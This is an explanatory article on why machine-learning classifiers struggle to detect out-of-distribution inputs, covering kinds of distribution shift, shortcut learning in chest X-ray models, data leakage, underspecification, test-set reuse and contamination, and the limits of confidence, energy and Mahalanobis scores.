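# Why machine-learning models cannot reliably detect out-of-distribution inputs, and what human checking of data and labels adds

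## Training data, test data and inputs from outside them

A machine-learning classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, using a rule fitted to labelled examples. Developers usually test a classifier on labelled examples that they kept out of training, then use it on unlabelled inputs, some of which do not resemble the training examples. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the attempt to identify each such input so that the system can decline to answer or pass the case to a person. The field took its present shape after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed standard ways to score both OOD detection and the related task of detecting a model's own mistakes. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in a set of university lecture notes titled *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, still counts OOD detection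 as unsolved.

### The same-distribution assumption

Suppose developers are building a classifier to tell cats from dogs. They collect photographs, have people label them, and divide them into three sets. They fit the model to the training set, then use the validation set to choose between versions of the model, for instance to decide how long to train or which design to keep. They don't look at the test set until they have made those choices. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a flexible enough model can score perfectly on its training set by memorising it. The division matters because memorised answers don't help the model classify photographs outside that set.

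A test score reliably indicates performance on new photographs only if every example in training, testing and use is drawn independently from the same distribution. A distribution is a source of examples, described by how often each kind of input and label occurs. Ten frames from one video of one cat, for instance, are not ten independent examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes this assumption of independent examples from one distribution as a contract. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, say that it rarely holds in practice.

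Where it does hold, it buys a good deal. Suppose the developers first fix the classifier and then draw n fresh test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a 1963 result about averages of bounded random quantities, gives

P(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nt²)

where true accuracy is the share of right answers over the whole distribution. Put 0.05 on the right-hand side, set n to 10,000, and solve: t = √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136. So with 95% confidence the measured accuracy lies within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. If the cat-dog classifier gets 94% of 10,000 test photographs right, its true accuracy is somewhere between 92.6% and 95.4%. Nothing in the formula depends on the size of the photographs, the design of the network or the difficulty of the task. The bound is even a little cautious, since it has to cover every possible accuracy. The usual bell-curve approximation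 gives a margin of one point at worst for 10,000 examples, and just under half a point for a classifier near 94%. Precision does get expensive, though: halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The guarantee holds only if the developers did not adjust the model after looking at its test results, and "true accuracy" means accuracy only on the distribution that supplied the test set. If the test photographs came from a pet-photo website, the guarantee does not extend to images from a camera above a cat flap at night. Testing on a million website photographs would establish the model's accuracy on that website to within 0.14 percentage points, but would not reduce the uncertainty about its accuracy on the cat-flap images.

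### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the distribution a model encounters in use. The joint distribution of an input X and its correct label Y factors in two ways. One combines P(X), how common each input is, with P(Y|X), how likely each label is for a given input. The other combines P(Y), how common each class is, with P(X|Y), how inputs are distributed within each class. The standard types of shift change one factor and leave the other in the pair fixed.

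Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not. In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a classifier trained on photographs is given cartoons, but the correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the more practical example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night.

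Label shift changes how common each class is, but not what the members of each class look like. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 98% of cats and 90% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on an even mix, but drops to 90.8% in a shelter where nine animals in ten are dogs. Every picture from the shelter could still have come from the training set, so a detector that examines one picture at a time can't detect the shift.

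Semantic shift occurs when a model receives inputs that belong to none of its trained classes. For example, a classifier trained only to label images "cat" or "dog" will mislabel a fox or an airplane, because neither label is correct. Researchers call inputs like the fox near-OOD and inputs like the airplane far-OOD, and generally expect near-OOD inputs to be harder to detect.

The labelling rule itself can also change, which is usually called concept shift. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a task that switches from distinguishing cats from dogs to distinguishing white animals from black ones, so the same pictures have new correct labels. In its most extreme example, every cat becomes a "dog" and every dog a "cat". The distribution of inputs, P(X), is then identical before and after the change, so inspecting the inputs cannot reveal it. This is why the textbook holds that learning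 a robust classifier is impossible without some assumption about how the old and new distributions relate.

These names are not fully settled. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats "semantic shift" and "label shift" as synonyms, while *From Approximation to Emergence* uses "semantic shift" for a change in some hidden factor or instruction that may not be visible in the input. It also warns of a more common mistake, naming a shift without checking that the part assumed to be stable is stable. For example, calling a blurred photograph of an animal covariate shift assumes that one can still tell which animal it is.

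People also cannot always tell which inputs fall outside the known classes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents used to train document classifiers, with categories such as letter, budget and resume. The same team had earlier built two extra test sets, one of 1,002 documents that belong to the known categories but come from a different source, and one of documents that belong to no category. Other researchers then tested classifiers on receipts and business cards as OOD inputs. But the collection already contains receipts, under budget, and business cards, under resume. The collection's creators had never published definitions of the categories, so the later researchers could not have known this. A classifier that correctly treated those receipts as belonging to a known category would have been marked wrong.

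### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

A developer who worries about shift may want several different things from a system, and the literature often slides between them.

OOD detection means deciding, for each input, whether it came from outside the training distribution. The cartoon cat and the airplane both did. OOD generalisation means answering correctly on such inputs, which is possible for the cartoon but impossible for the airplane. The two aims can conflict, because if a system flags every cartoon, its correct labels for cartoon cats don't count. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, resolves the conflict by type of shift, so an ideal system would answer correctly under covariate shift and flag the input under semantic shift.

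Failure prediction means predicting whether the model's answer is wrong, wherever the input came from. Outlier detection means finding unusual inputs, which may still come from the training distribution. A hairless cat, for example, may turn up once in a thousand training photographs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such inputs need not indicate any distribution shift.

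OOD detection and failure prediction are the pair that people most often treat as one task. They agree on the easy cases and disagree on the rest:

| Input and the model's answer | Ideal OOD detector | Ideal failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a cat, "cat" | accepts | accepts |
| Dog photo from the usual source, "cat" | accepts | rejects |
| Cartoon cat, "cat" | rejects | accepts |
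| Airplane, "dog" | rejects | rejects |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes that include cats and dogs. The test images were brightened step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at the first step, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. At the first step, a detector that rejected every brightened image would have discarded about four right answers for each wrong one. It is unclear at which step the images become OOD, and some of the brightest are so washed out that their labels are open to doubt.

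The same researchers then used their knowledge of where each image came from to simulate a perfect OOD detector, which they tested on 27 OOD datasets with two network designs. In the experiments where the OOD images belonged to new classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the model's errors. The rest were errors on in-distribution (ID) inputs, which a perfect OOD detector accepts by definition. The detector missed more errors under covariate shift.

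That 93% probably overstates how good the detector is, because it depends on the proportion of OOD images. If a classifier is wrong on 6% of 10,000 familiar pictures and on all of 10,000 added airplanes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,600 errors, or 94%. With only 100 airplanes, it catches 100 of 700, or 14%, because when unfamiliar inputs are uncommon, most errors are on familiar ones.

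### Scores, thresholds and grades

In practice, a detector gives each input a score and accepts the input if the score reaches a threshold. The score should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The simplest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. A typical classifier assigns a probability to each class, and these add up to one. The cat-dog classifier might assign 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, which makes its confidence 90%. Given an airplane, it must still divide the probability between cat and dog, so its confidence can never fall below 50% and may be far higher.

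Researchers evaluate detectors mainly by two numbers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input is scored as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. FPR@95 (false positive rate at 95%) is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. For example, if the threshold accepts 950 of 1,000 cat and dog photographs and 200 of 1,000 airplane photographs, FPR@95 is 20%. Lower is better, but Li, Lu and colleagues found an average above 60% for confidence and similar scores on large image classifiers.

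Neither number takes into account how common OOD inputs are, though that frequency matters to users. Garov and Chaudhuri model the inputs met in use as a mixture, with a share α from the OOD distribution and the rest from the training distribution. Suppose α is 1% and 10,000 pictures arrive. A detector with an FPR@95 of 20% correctly rejects 80 of the 100 OOD pictures. It also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495, so only about one in seven of the pictures it rejects is OOD.

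A detector's measured performance also depends on which inputs it is supposed to accept. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) compares plain confidence with GradNorm, a score computed from the network's gradients. When the detector was supposed to accept all the ordinary test images, confidence had an FPR@95 27.54% worse than GradNorm's. When it was supposed to accept only the images that the model had classified correctly, confidence was 16.55% better. The scores were the same in both comparisons, but only the first penalises a detector for giving a low score to an in-distribution image that the model misclassified.

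In experiments reported in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, got about 18% of the ordinary test images wrong. The paper proposes using one score and threshold to decide whether the input is ID and another to decide whether to trust the label. Adding a separate OOD score to plain confidence helped clearly with far-OOD inputs but only marginally with near-OOD ones. A good OOD score is no substitute for a good failure predictor. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that detectors designed for OOD inputs consistently do worse than plain confidence at predicting a classifier's own errors.

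### Confidence and calibration

Many deployed systems use confidence this way. They act on an answer when confidence is above some threshold and otherwise abstain, meaning they decline to answer or hand the input to someone else. For that, confidence only has to rank right answers above wrong ones. But it can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level.

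Calibration describes a whole set of answers, so nobody can check it on a single picture. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence ranks its answers usefully. Valdenegro-Toro gives the extreme example of a model that is right 94% of the time and reports 94% confidence on every input. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

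Calibration, like accuracy, is specific to a distribution, so a result measured on held-out examples may not hold after a shift. Valdenegro-Toro reproduces an experiment in which researchers corrupted test images with increasing severity. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened as the corruption got worse, for several different methods of estimating uncertainty. Under semantic shift, the cat-dog classifier is wrong about every airplane, yet its confidence is at least 50% on each one.

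## What a held-out test score measures

When developers split a dataset at random, the training and test sets share cameras, annotators and the same few hospitals or websites. The guarantee for held-out accuracy depends on this similarity. But a rule that works only on this collection will also score well, and the developers may not find out that it fails elsewhere until they use the model there.

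### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the collected data but is not reliably connected to the task. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented one in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. Their 158,323 chest X-rays came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's.

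The study measured AUROC, here the chance that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Oddly, it did much worse on each training hospital alone, with 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

The pooled figure is higher because most of the pairs it compares contain one image from each hospital. In about 73% of all pairs, the X-ray with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score than every NIH image, even if it guesses on the pairs from a single hospital. When the researchers ranked the images by hospital alone, they got an AUROC of 0.861.

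A separate network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether networks exploit this, the researchers built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, and only the share of cases from each hospital changed.

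| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC on held-out images, same hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced dataset gave the lowest held-out score and the highest score in Indiana, so a developer choosing by held-out score would have ranked the best of these five networks last. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, but the drop from held-out to Indiana score is statistically significant for all four unbalanced datasets. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals still had the highest Indiana score of the three, at 0.815 against 0.725 and 0.756. Pooling the hospitals may well have helped, but not nearly as much as a developer would have expected from the held-out score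 of 0.931.

Using data from only one hospital would not have removed the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient X-rays from emergency ones every time, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

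Newer work finds the same thing in other kinds of data. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests few-shot audio classifiers, which learn a new class of sound from one or five examples. Their accuracy falls when the background noise no longer matches the class, and falls further when test clips of one class have backgrounds that belonged to another. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tests classifiers that estimate a language learner's level from a language model's internal representation of an essay. Exams set different topics at different levels, so a classifier can do well on a random split by recognising the topic. When the researchers withheld whole collections of essays from training, the classifiers failed to generalise to them.

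### Leakage

Zech and colleagues kept all images from each NIH or Mount Sinai patient on the same side of the split between training and test data. When researchers don't do this, a network can recognise a patient from the training data and output the label it learned for that patient. The score then measures performance on patients the network has already seen, although researchers usually use it to support claims about new patients. Such overlap is a form of leakage, in which a flaw in how researchers collect, prepare or divide the data gives the model information it won't have in use.

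Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort leakage into eight types under three headings. The first is poor separation of training and test data. Duplicates may appear in both, or researchers may use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose the model's input variables. The second is illegitimate inputs, such as a model that predicts high blood pressure from a list of medicines that includes blood-pressure drugs. The third is a test set that doesn't match the population in the claim. Besides repeated patients, this covers models trained on data from after the period they are supposed to predict, and an autism study that left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Kapoor and Narayanan also put the pneumonia networks here, as a case of sampling bias, so whether a shortcut counts as leakage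 depends partly on who is classifying it. Researchers can deal with repeated patients by splitting the same data again, but for a hospital shortcut they need data from another hospital.

They found 22 reviews, from 17 scientific fields, that had identified such errors in 294 papers in total. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These totals don't give a rate for science as a whole, because they searched for reviews that had found problems. Among the reviews that reported how many papers they examined, the share with errors ranged from 18 of 122 in a survey of brain imaging to all 17 in one of satellite imaging. A review of legal prediction found errors in 156 of 171 papers. The true numbers could easily be higher, since most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

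Kapoor and Narayanan also reran published work on predicting civil wars. Every paper they examined that claimed complex models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, contained leakage. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

### Underspecification

Models with the same test score can still differ, even when the data are clean and contain no shortcuts. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training.

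The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies with nearly the same ordinary score could therefore easily be five points apart on the pixelated images, and the ordinary scores barely predicted which copy would do better. The spread depends on the type of corruption. For brightened images, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

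Copies with nearly the same average accuracy can also disagree on many individual images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, the copies' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Yet any two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with about 25% on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes. A larger and more accurate model, first trained on a much bigger collection, showed the same pattern less strongly.

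The researchers also trained ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth. The comparison on the fifth type used only 287 images, though the difference in spread across the ten copies was larger than chance would readily explain.

Underspecification differs from learning a shortcut that works on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious moles. Ink predicted cancer in those data, so retraining the classifier would probably produce the same fault. With the 50 ImageNet copies, the data did not favour any one way of handling pixelated images, so the seed determined how each copy handled them. A developer who tests one copy on unfamiliar inputs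 therefore learns only about that copy and needs to test again after retraining.

### Reusing the test set

If developers try many models on one test set and report the best, part of the winning score is luck, and the margin of error for a single model is too narrow. For models fixed in advance, the damage is small. To cover 1,000 models at once, divide the 5% chance of error among them, and for 10,000 test examples Hoeffding's bound becomes

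t = √(ln(40 × 1,000) / 20,000) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3 percentage points in place of 1.4. The bound no longer applies when each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones, as it does in ordinary research. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, points out that people can overfit to a public test set even if the only thing they learn is whether the latest attempt beat the one before. This is why competition organisers keep a further private set for the final ranking.

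By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid crowd workers the same instructions. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet test set than on the original, and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model scored 82.9% on the original test set and 72.2% on the new one.

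Chance in drawing 10,000 new images could account for about one point of the drop, leaving over-tuning and distribution shift as possible causes of the rest. The researchers separated these by comparing models of different ages. Later models came from more rounds of tuning, so over-tuning should have made them lose more, but they lost slightly less. AlexNet, one of the oldest networks tested, dropped 12.5 points, and the best model dropped 10.7. Each point gained on the old images corresponded to a gain of 1.1 points on the new ones for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models also stayed in almost the same order. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't rule out over-tuning that lowers every model's score by the same amount.

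The researchers also had direct evidence of distribution shift. Crowd workers saw grids of images and picked those that showed a given class. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers built three test sets from one pool of candidates, with average selection frequencies of 0.73, 0.85 and 0.93, and removed wrong labels by hand. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the first set, 3.2 points lower on the second and 2.1 points higher on the third. The choice of selection frequency, a detail of data cleaning that few users of the benchmark would think about, made a difference of about 14 points in average accuracy.

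The headline drop came from the 0.73 set, which the team had matched to the original images on selection frequency, so the new images looked no harder. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed that this matching was biased. The new candidates were generally harder to recognise than the old images, and some got a high selection frequency from ten or so workers partly by luck. They compare this to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. The coins kept have the same record as coins that always land heads, but they are still fair. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

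So over-tuning can explain at most a small part of the ImageNet drop, and perhaps none of it. This suggests that over-tuning did not greatly inflate scores on large image benchmarks of that period. It is weaker evidence about small test sets, and it does not apply to models whose training data included the test.

### Test items in the training data

Language models train on text from the web, where many benchmark questions appear with their answers. A question that was in the training data is no longer held out, even if it is labeled as test data. The surest way to avoid this contamination is to use questions written after the model's training data cutoff.

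*Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tests two models on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Qwen2.5-14B, which is small enough to run on a personal computer, answered 67.0% of 529,939 clues that it had plausibly seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8, a far stronger model, answered 96.0% of a random sample of 300. The researchers then tested both models on clues from after their training cutoffs. They rightly do not treat the gap between old and new clues as a measure of contamination, because new clues can concern events that a model has never read about, and it might do worse on them even if it had memorised no old clues. Fresh questions give a score that memorisation has not inflated, but the difference between fresh and old scores combines the loss of memorised answers with a real shift in subject matter.

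The same uncertainty now affects tests designed to be OOD. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers in the ImageNet era built such tests from image styles absent from the training set. Today's web-scale training sets cover so many styles that they may well include the ones in these tests. Cartoon cats are OOD for a classifier trained on photographs but probably not for a model trained on a large part of the web, so a good score on them no longer shows that the model can handle a new style.

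### Splitting by structure or by source

When the training and test sets are too alike, developers can split the data so that they differ in a chosen way. SCAN, published by Lake and Baroni in 2018, splits its data by the structure of the examples, which are commands in a small artificial language that a model has to translate into actions. The neural networks of the time were almost perfect on random splits, but failed badly when the test commands used a verb in combinations missing from training or were longer than any training command. These networks were small and trained only on SCAN, so the result does not show what current language models can do. It is still a clear example of a near-perfect held-out score that did not show the networks had learned the rules of the language.

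WILDS, a collection of datasets that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, divides real data by source. One dataset has wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its test photographs come from cameras at new locations. Another has satellite images from 2002 to 2013 for training and from 2016 to 2018 for testing, and the model is scored on the region of the world where it does worst. In a third, Camelyon17, the model predicts whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the test patches come from a hospital absent from the training data.

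Splits like these still expose large drops. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trains detectors of machine-written text on nine of the ten kinds of writing in a standard collection and tests them on the tenth. The detector scored well below its ordinary score in all ten rounds. Detectors trained on one benchmark and tested on another did worse still. The drop is also much smaller when measured by AUROC than at a strict threshold, where the detector may wrongly flag only 1% of human texts. Performance can drop even when the new source is similar to the old one. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, describe a network for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.76 on one set of patients and 0.67 on another from the same institution, collected over a partly overlapping period.

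A more ambitious proposal is to make the test set as different from the training data as the task allows. If the task is to describe what a computer program will do, developers might train on Python and C++, add Lisp for validation, and test only on Java. A model that passes can do more than recognise familiar styles of Python. Java belongs in this test because the developers meant the task to cover programs in general. If they only wanted a tool for Python, a better test would be Python written in an unusual style for an unusual purpose. The right test depends on what people want the model for, which no statistic computed from the training data can determine.

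Each such test quickly becomes less useful. Once developers have seen the Java results and changed the model in response, Java is in effect another validation set, and the next score partly measures how well they have fitted the model to Java. They need several different tests in reserve and should use each one sparingly. However many Java programs the test contains, it covers only one programming language, so the result reveals little about how much accuracy varies between languages. The same is true of a test on X-rays from one new hospital.

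### Accuracy on the line

The ordinary test score often predicts how well a model will perform on data from a different distribution. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's ID accuracy against its accuracy on a shifted test set. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models on a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test and 98.4% on the later satellite images. For wildlife photographs from new cameras, it explained 88.1% among models first trained on ImageNet, but only 53.6% among those trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line.

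Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², and each classifier a skill s. Let the classifier get an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives a rescaled accuracy that is a linear function of skill. This holds for any μ and σ, so a classifier's rescaled accuracies on two test sets are linear functions of each other. Miller and colleagues used the same rescaling in their plots.

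Even a perfect linear relationship between old and new accuracy is more useful for ranking models than for predicting their new accuracy. On the rebuilt ImageNet set, new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times old accuracy minus 20.2 percentage points, so a model that scored 80% on the old set would score about 68.6% on the new one. Nobody could have known the 20.2-point offset before collecting and labelling the new images.

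The simple model also assumes that every classifier finds the same images hard. That assumption fails when classifiers use shortcuts, because a misleading background makes an image hard only for a classifier that relies on backgrounds. Miller and colleagues themselves found widely scattered accuracies in the tumour data from WILDS. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

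Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, re-examined the tumour data and found that the relation could be inverse. They retrained the final layer of each of ten pretrained networks for one to ten passes through the data. Within almost every network, the versions with higher ID accuracy tended to have lower accuracy at the new hospital. The ID differences were small, and the trend became obvious only when the researchers added classifiers trained to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted only the ten-pass versions of all the networks on one chart, much as earlier studies had done. They found inverse relations, to varying extents, in four of five further datasets. In such cases, a developer who picks the model with the highest ID accuracy will miss the one that works best elsewhere. Sanyal,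 Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that noisy data, including wrong labels, can reverse the relation when the inputs also contain many irrelevant features.

More recently, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) question whether the line was ever good evidence that shortcuts are rare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, they argue that it can come from averaging over very different OOD examples. They searched shifted test sets for coherent groups of examples on which the overall pattern fails. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at a second hospital, although their average there was high. Because the researchers were looking for such groups, the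 75% is an extreme and not a typical figure.

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular OOD benchmarks show a linear relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy because they contain no shift that would make a shortcut harmful. Methods that avoid shortcuts would then have no chance to show an advantage. This would explain an earlier result from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which compared nine training methods on seven datasets with several sources each and found that careful ordinary training did as well as methods designed for unfamiliar sources.

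The line is probably a fair guide for mild shifts, such as a rebuilt test set or next year's satellite images, but a poor one when a model uses the hospital, background or topic as a proxy for the label. A developer can't tell from the ID score which kind of shift a new source will bring. To find out, the developer needs enough labelled examples from that source to check accuracy on separate groups of patients or images as well as on average.

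## Why a classifier's confidence and features miss unfamiliar inputs

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors try to identify unfamiliar inputs using numbers that a trained classifier already computes. They calculate a familiarity score from either the classifier's outputs or its features, which are the numbers it computes just before its final classification step. Developers can do this before they have labelled examples from a new source, without retraining the classifier or guessing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will look like.

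### Output scores and feature distance

The final step of a typical network computes one number per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

P(class c) = exp(z_c) / Σ exp(z_k)

where z_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all the classes. If the cat-dog classifier gives a picture a logit of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, the probability of cat is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88%. The highest of the class probabilities is the model's confidence, which OOD researchers call the maximum softmax probability.

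Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of 13 and 11 also give 88%. The energy score keeps the information about their overall size:

energy score = log Σ exp(z_k)

This is 3.1 for the first pair of logits and 13.1 for the second. The idea is that a familiar picture of a cat should produce a large logit for "cat", while an unfamiliar object should produce small logits for every class.

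The best-known feature-based score uses the Mahalanobis distance. Developers run the training images through the network and record the average features of each class, μ_c. They also record the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For a new input with features h, the score is

score = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

This is the squared distance to the nearest class average, with a minus sign so that familiar inputs score higher. The matrix Σ⁻¹ converts distance to units of the usual spread. Suppose the features of cats have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 10 in another, uncorrelated direction. A picture five units from the cat average has a squared distance of 25 along the first direction but only 0.25 along the second, where five units is an ordinary difference.

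### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common kind of network eventually becomes more confident, not less, as inputs get further from the training data. The proof covers networks built from linear steps and ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

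For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear function of its input, with logits Vx + a for some matrix V and vector a. There are finitely many on-off patterns, and each corresponds to a convex region of inputs, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. As an input x is multiplied by a larger and larger factor α, it moves along a straight line, so it cannot leave a region and later return. Because there are finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From then on, the gap between two logits is a constant plus α times another constant, so for large α it grows in proportion to α.

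With two classes, confidence is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), so a gap of 2 gives 88% confidence. Moving the input five times as far out increases the gap to about 10 and the confidence to 99.995%, although the input looks no more like a cat. Hein and colleagues show that for almost every starting input, the confidence in some class approaches 100% as α grows, provided that no two classes have identical rows in V. Identical rows would mean that the two classes' logits differ only by a constant throughout a region, which they find hard to imagine in a normally trained network.

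Temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, doesn't help. If the constant is 10, the input reaches the same confidence when it is about ten times as far away. The energy score can also fail, because it rises if the largest logit grows with α, which makes the input appear more familiar. The Mahalanobis score usually catches such an input, because the features also become a linear function of α and normally move further from every class average as α grows.

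The problem comes from the design of the network, and other designs avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink towards zero as the input gets further from the training examples. If an input is far from all the training examples, every logit is close to zero and the confidence approaches one divided by the number of classes, which is 50% for a classifier that separates cats from dogs.

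The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded. Hein and colleagues tested images by multiplying the pixel values of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. They then brought the pixel values back into the valid range. Each of the four networks they had trained in the ordinary way was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

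The researchers constructed those images to provoke high confidence, so the rates are poor evidence of how often ordinary pictures do so. With ordinary pictures, confidence tends to be lower when the source is unfamiliar. The CIFAR-10 network averaged 94.9% confidence on its own test images and 80.0% on photographs of house numbers, none of which belonged to any of its classes. But the two sets of scores overlapped so much that a threshold accepting 95% of the familiar images also accepted 78.3% of the house numbers.

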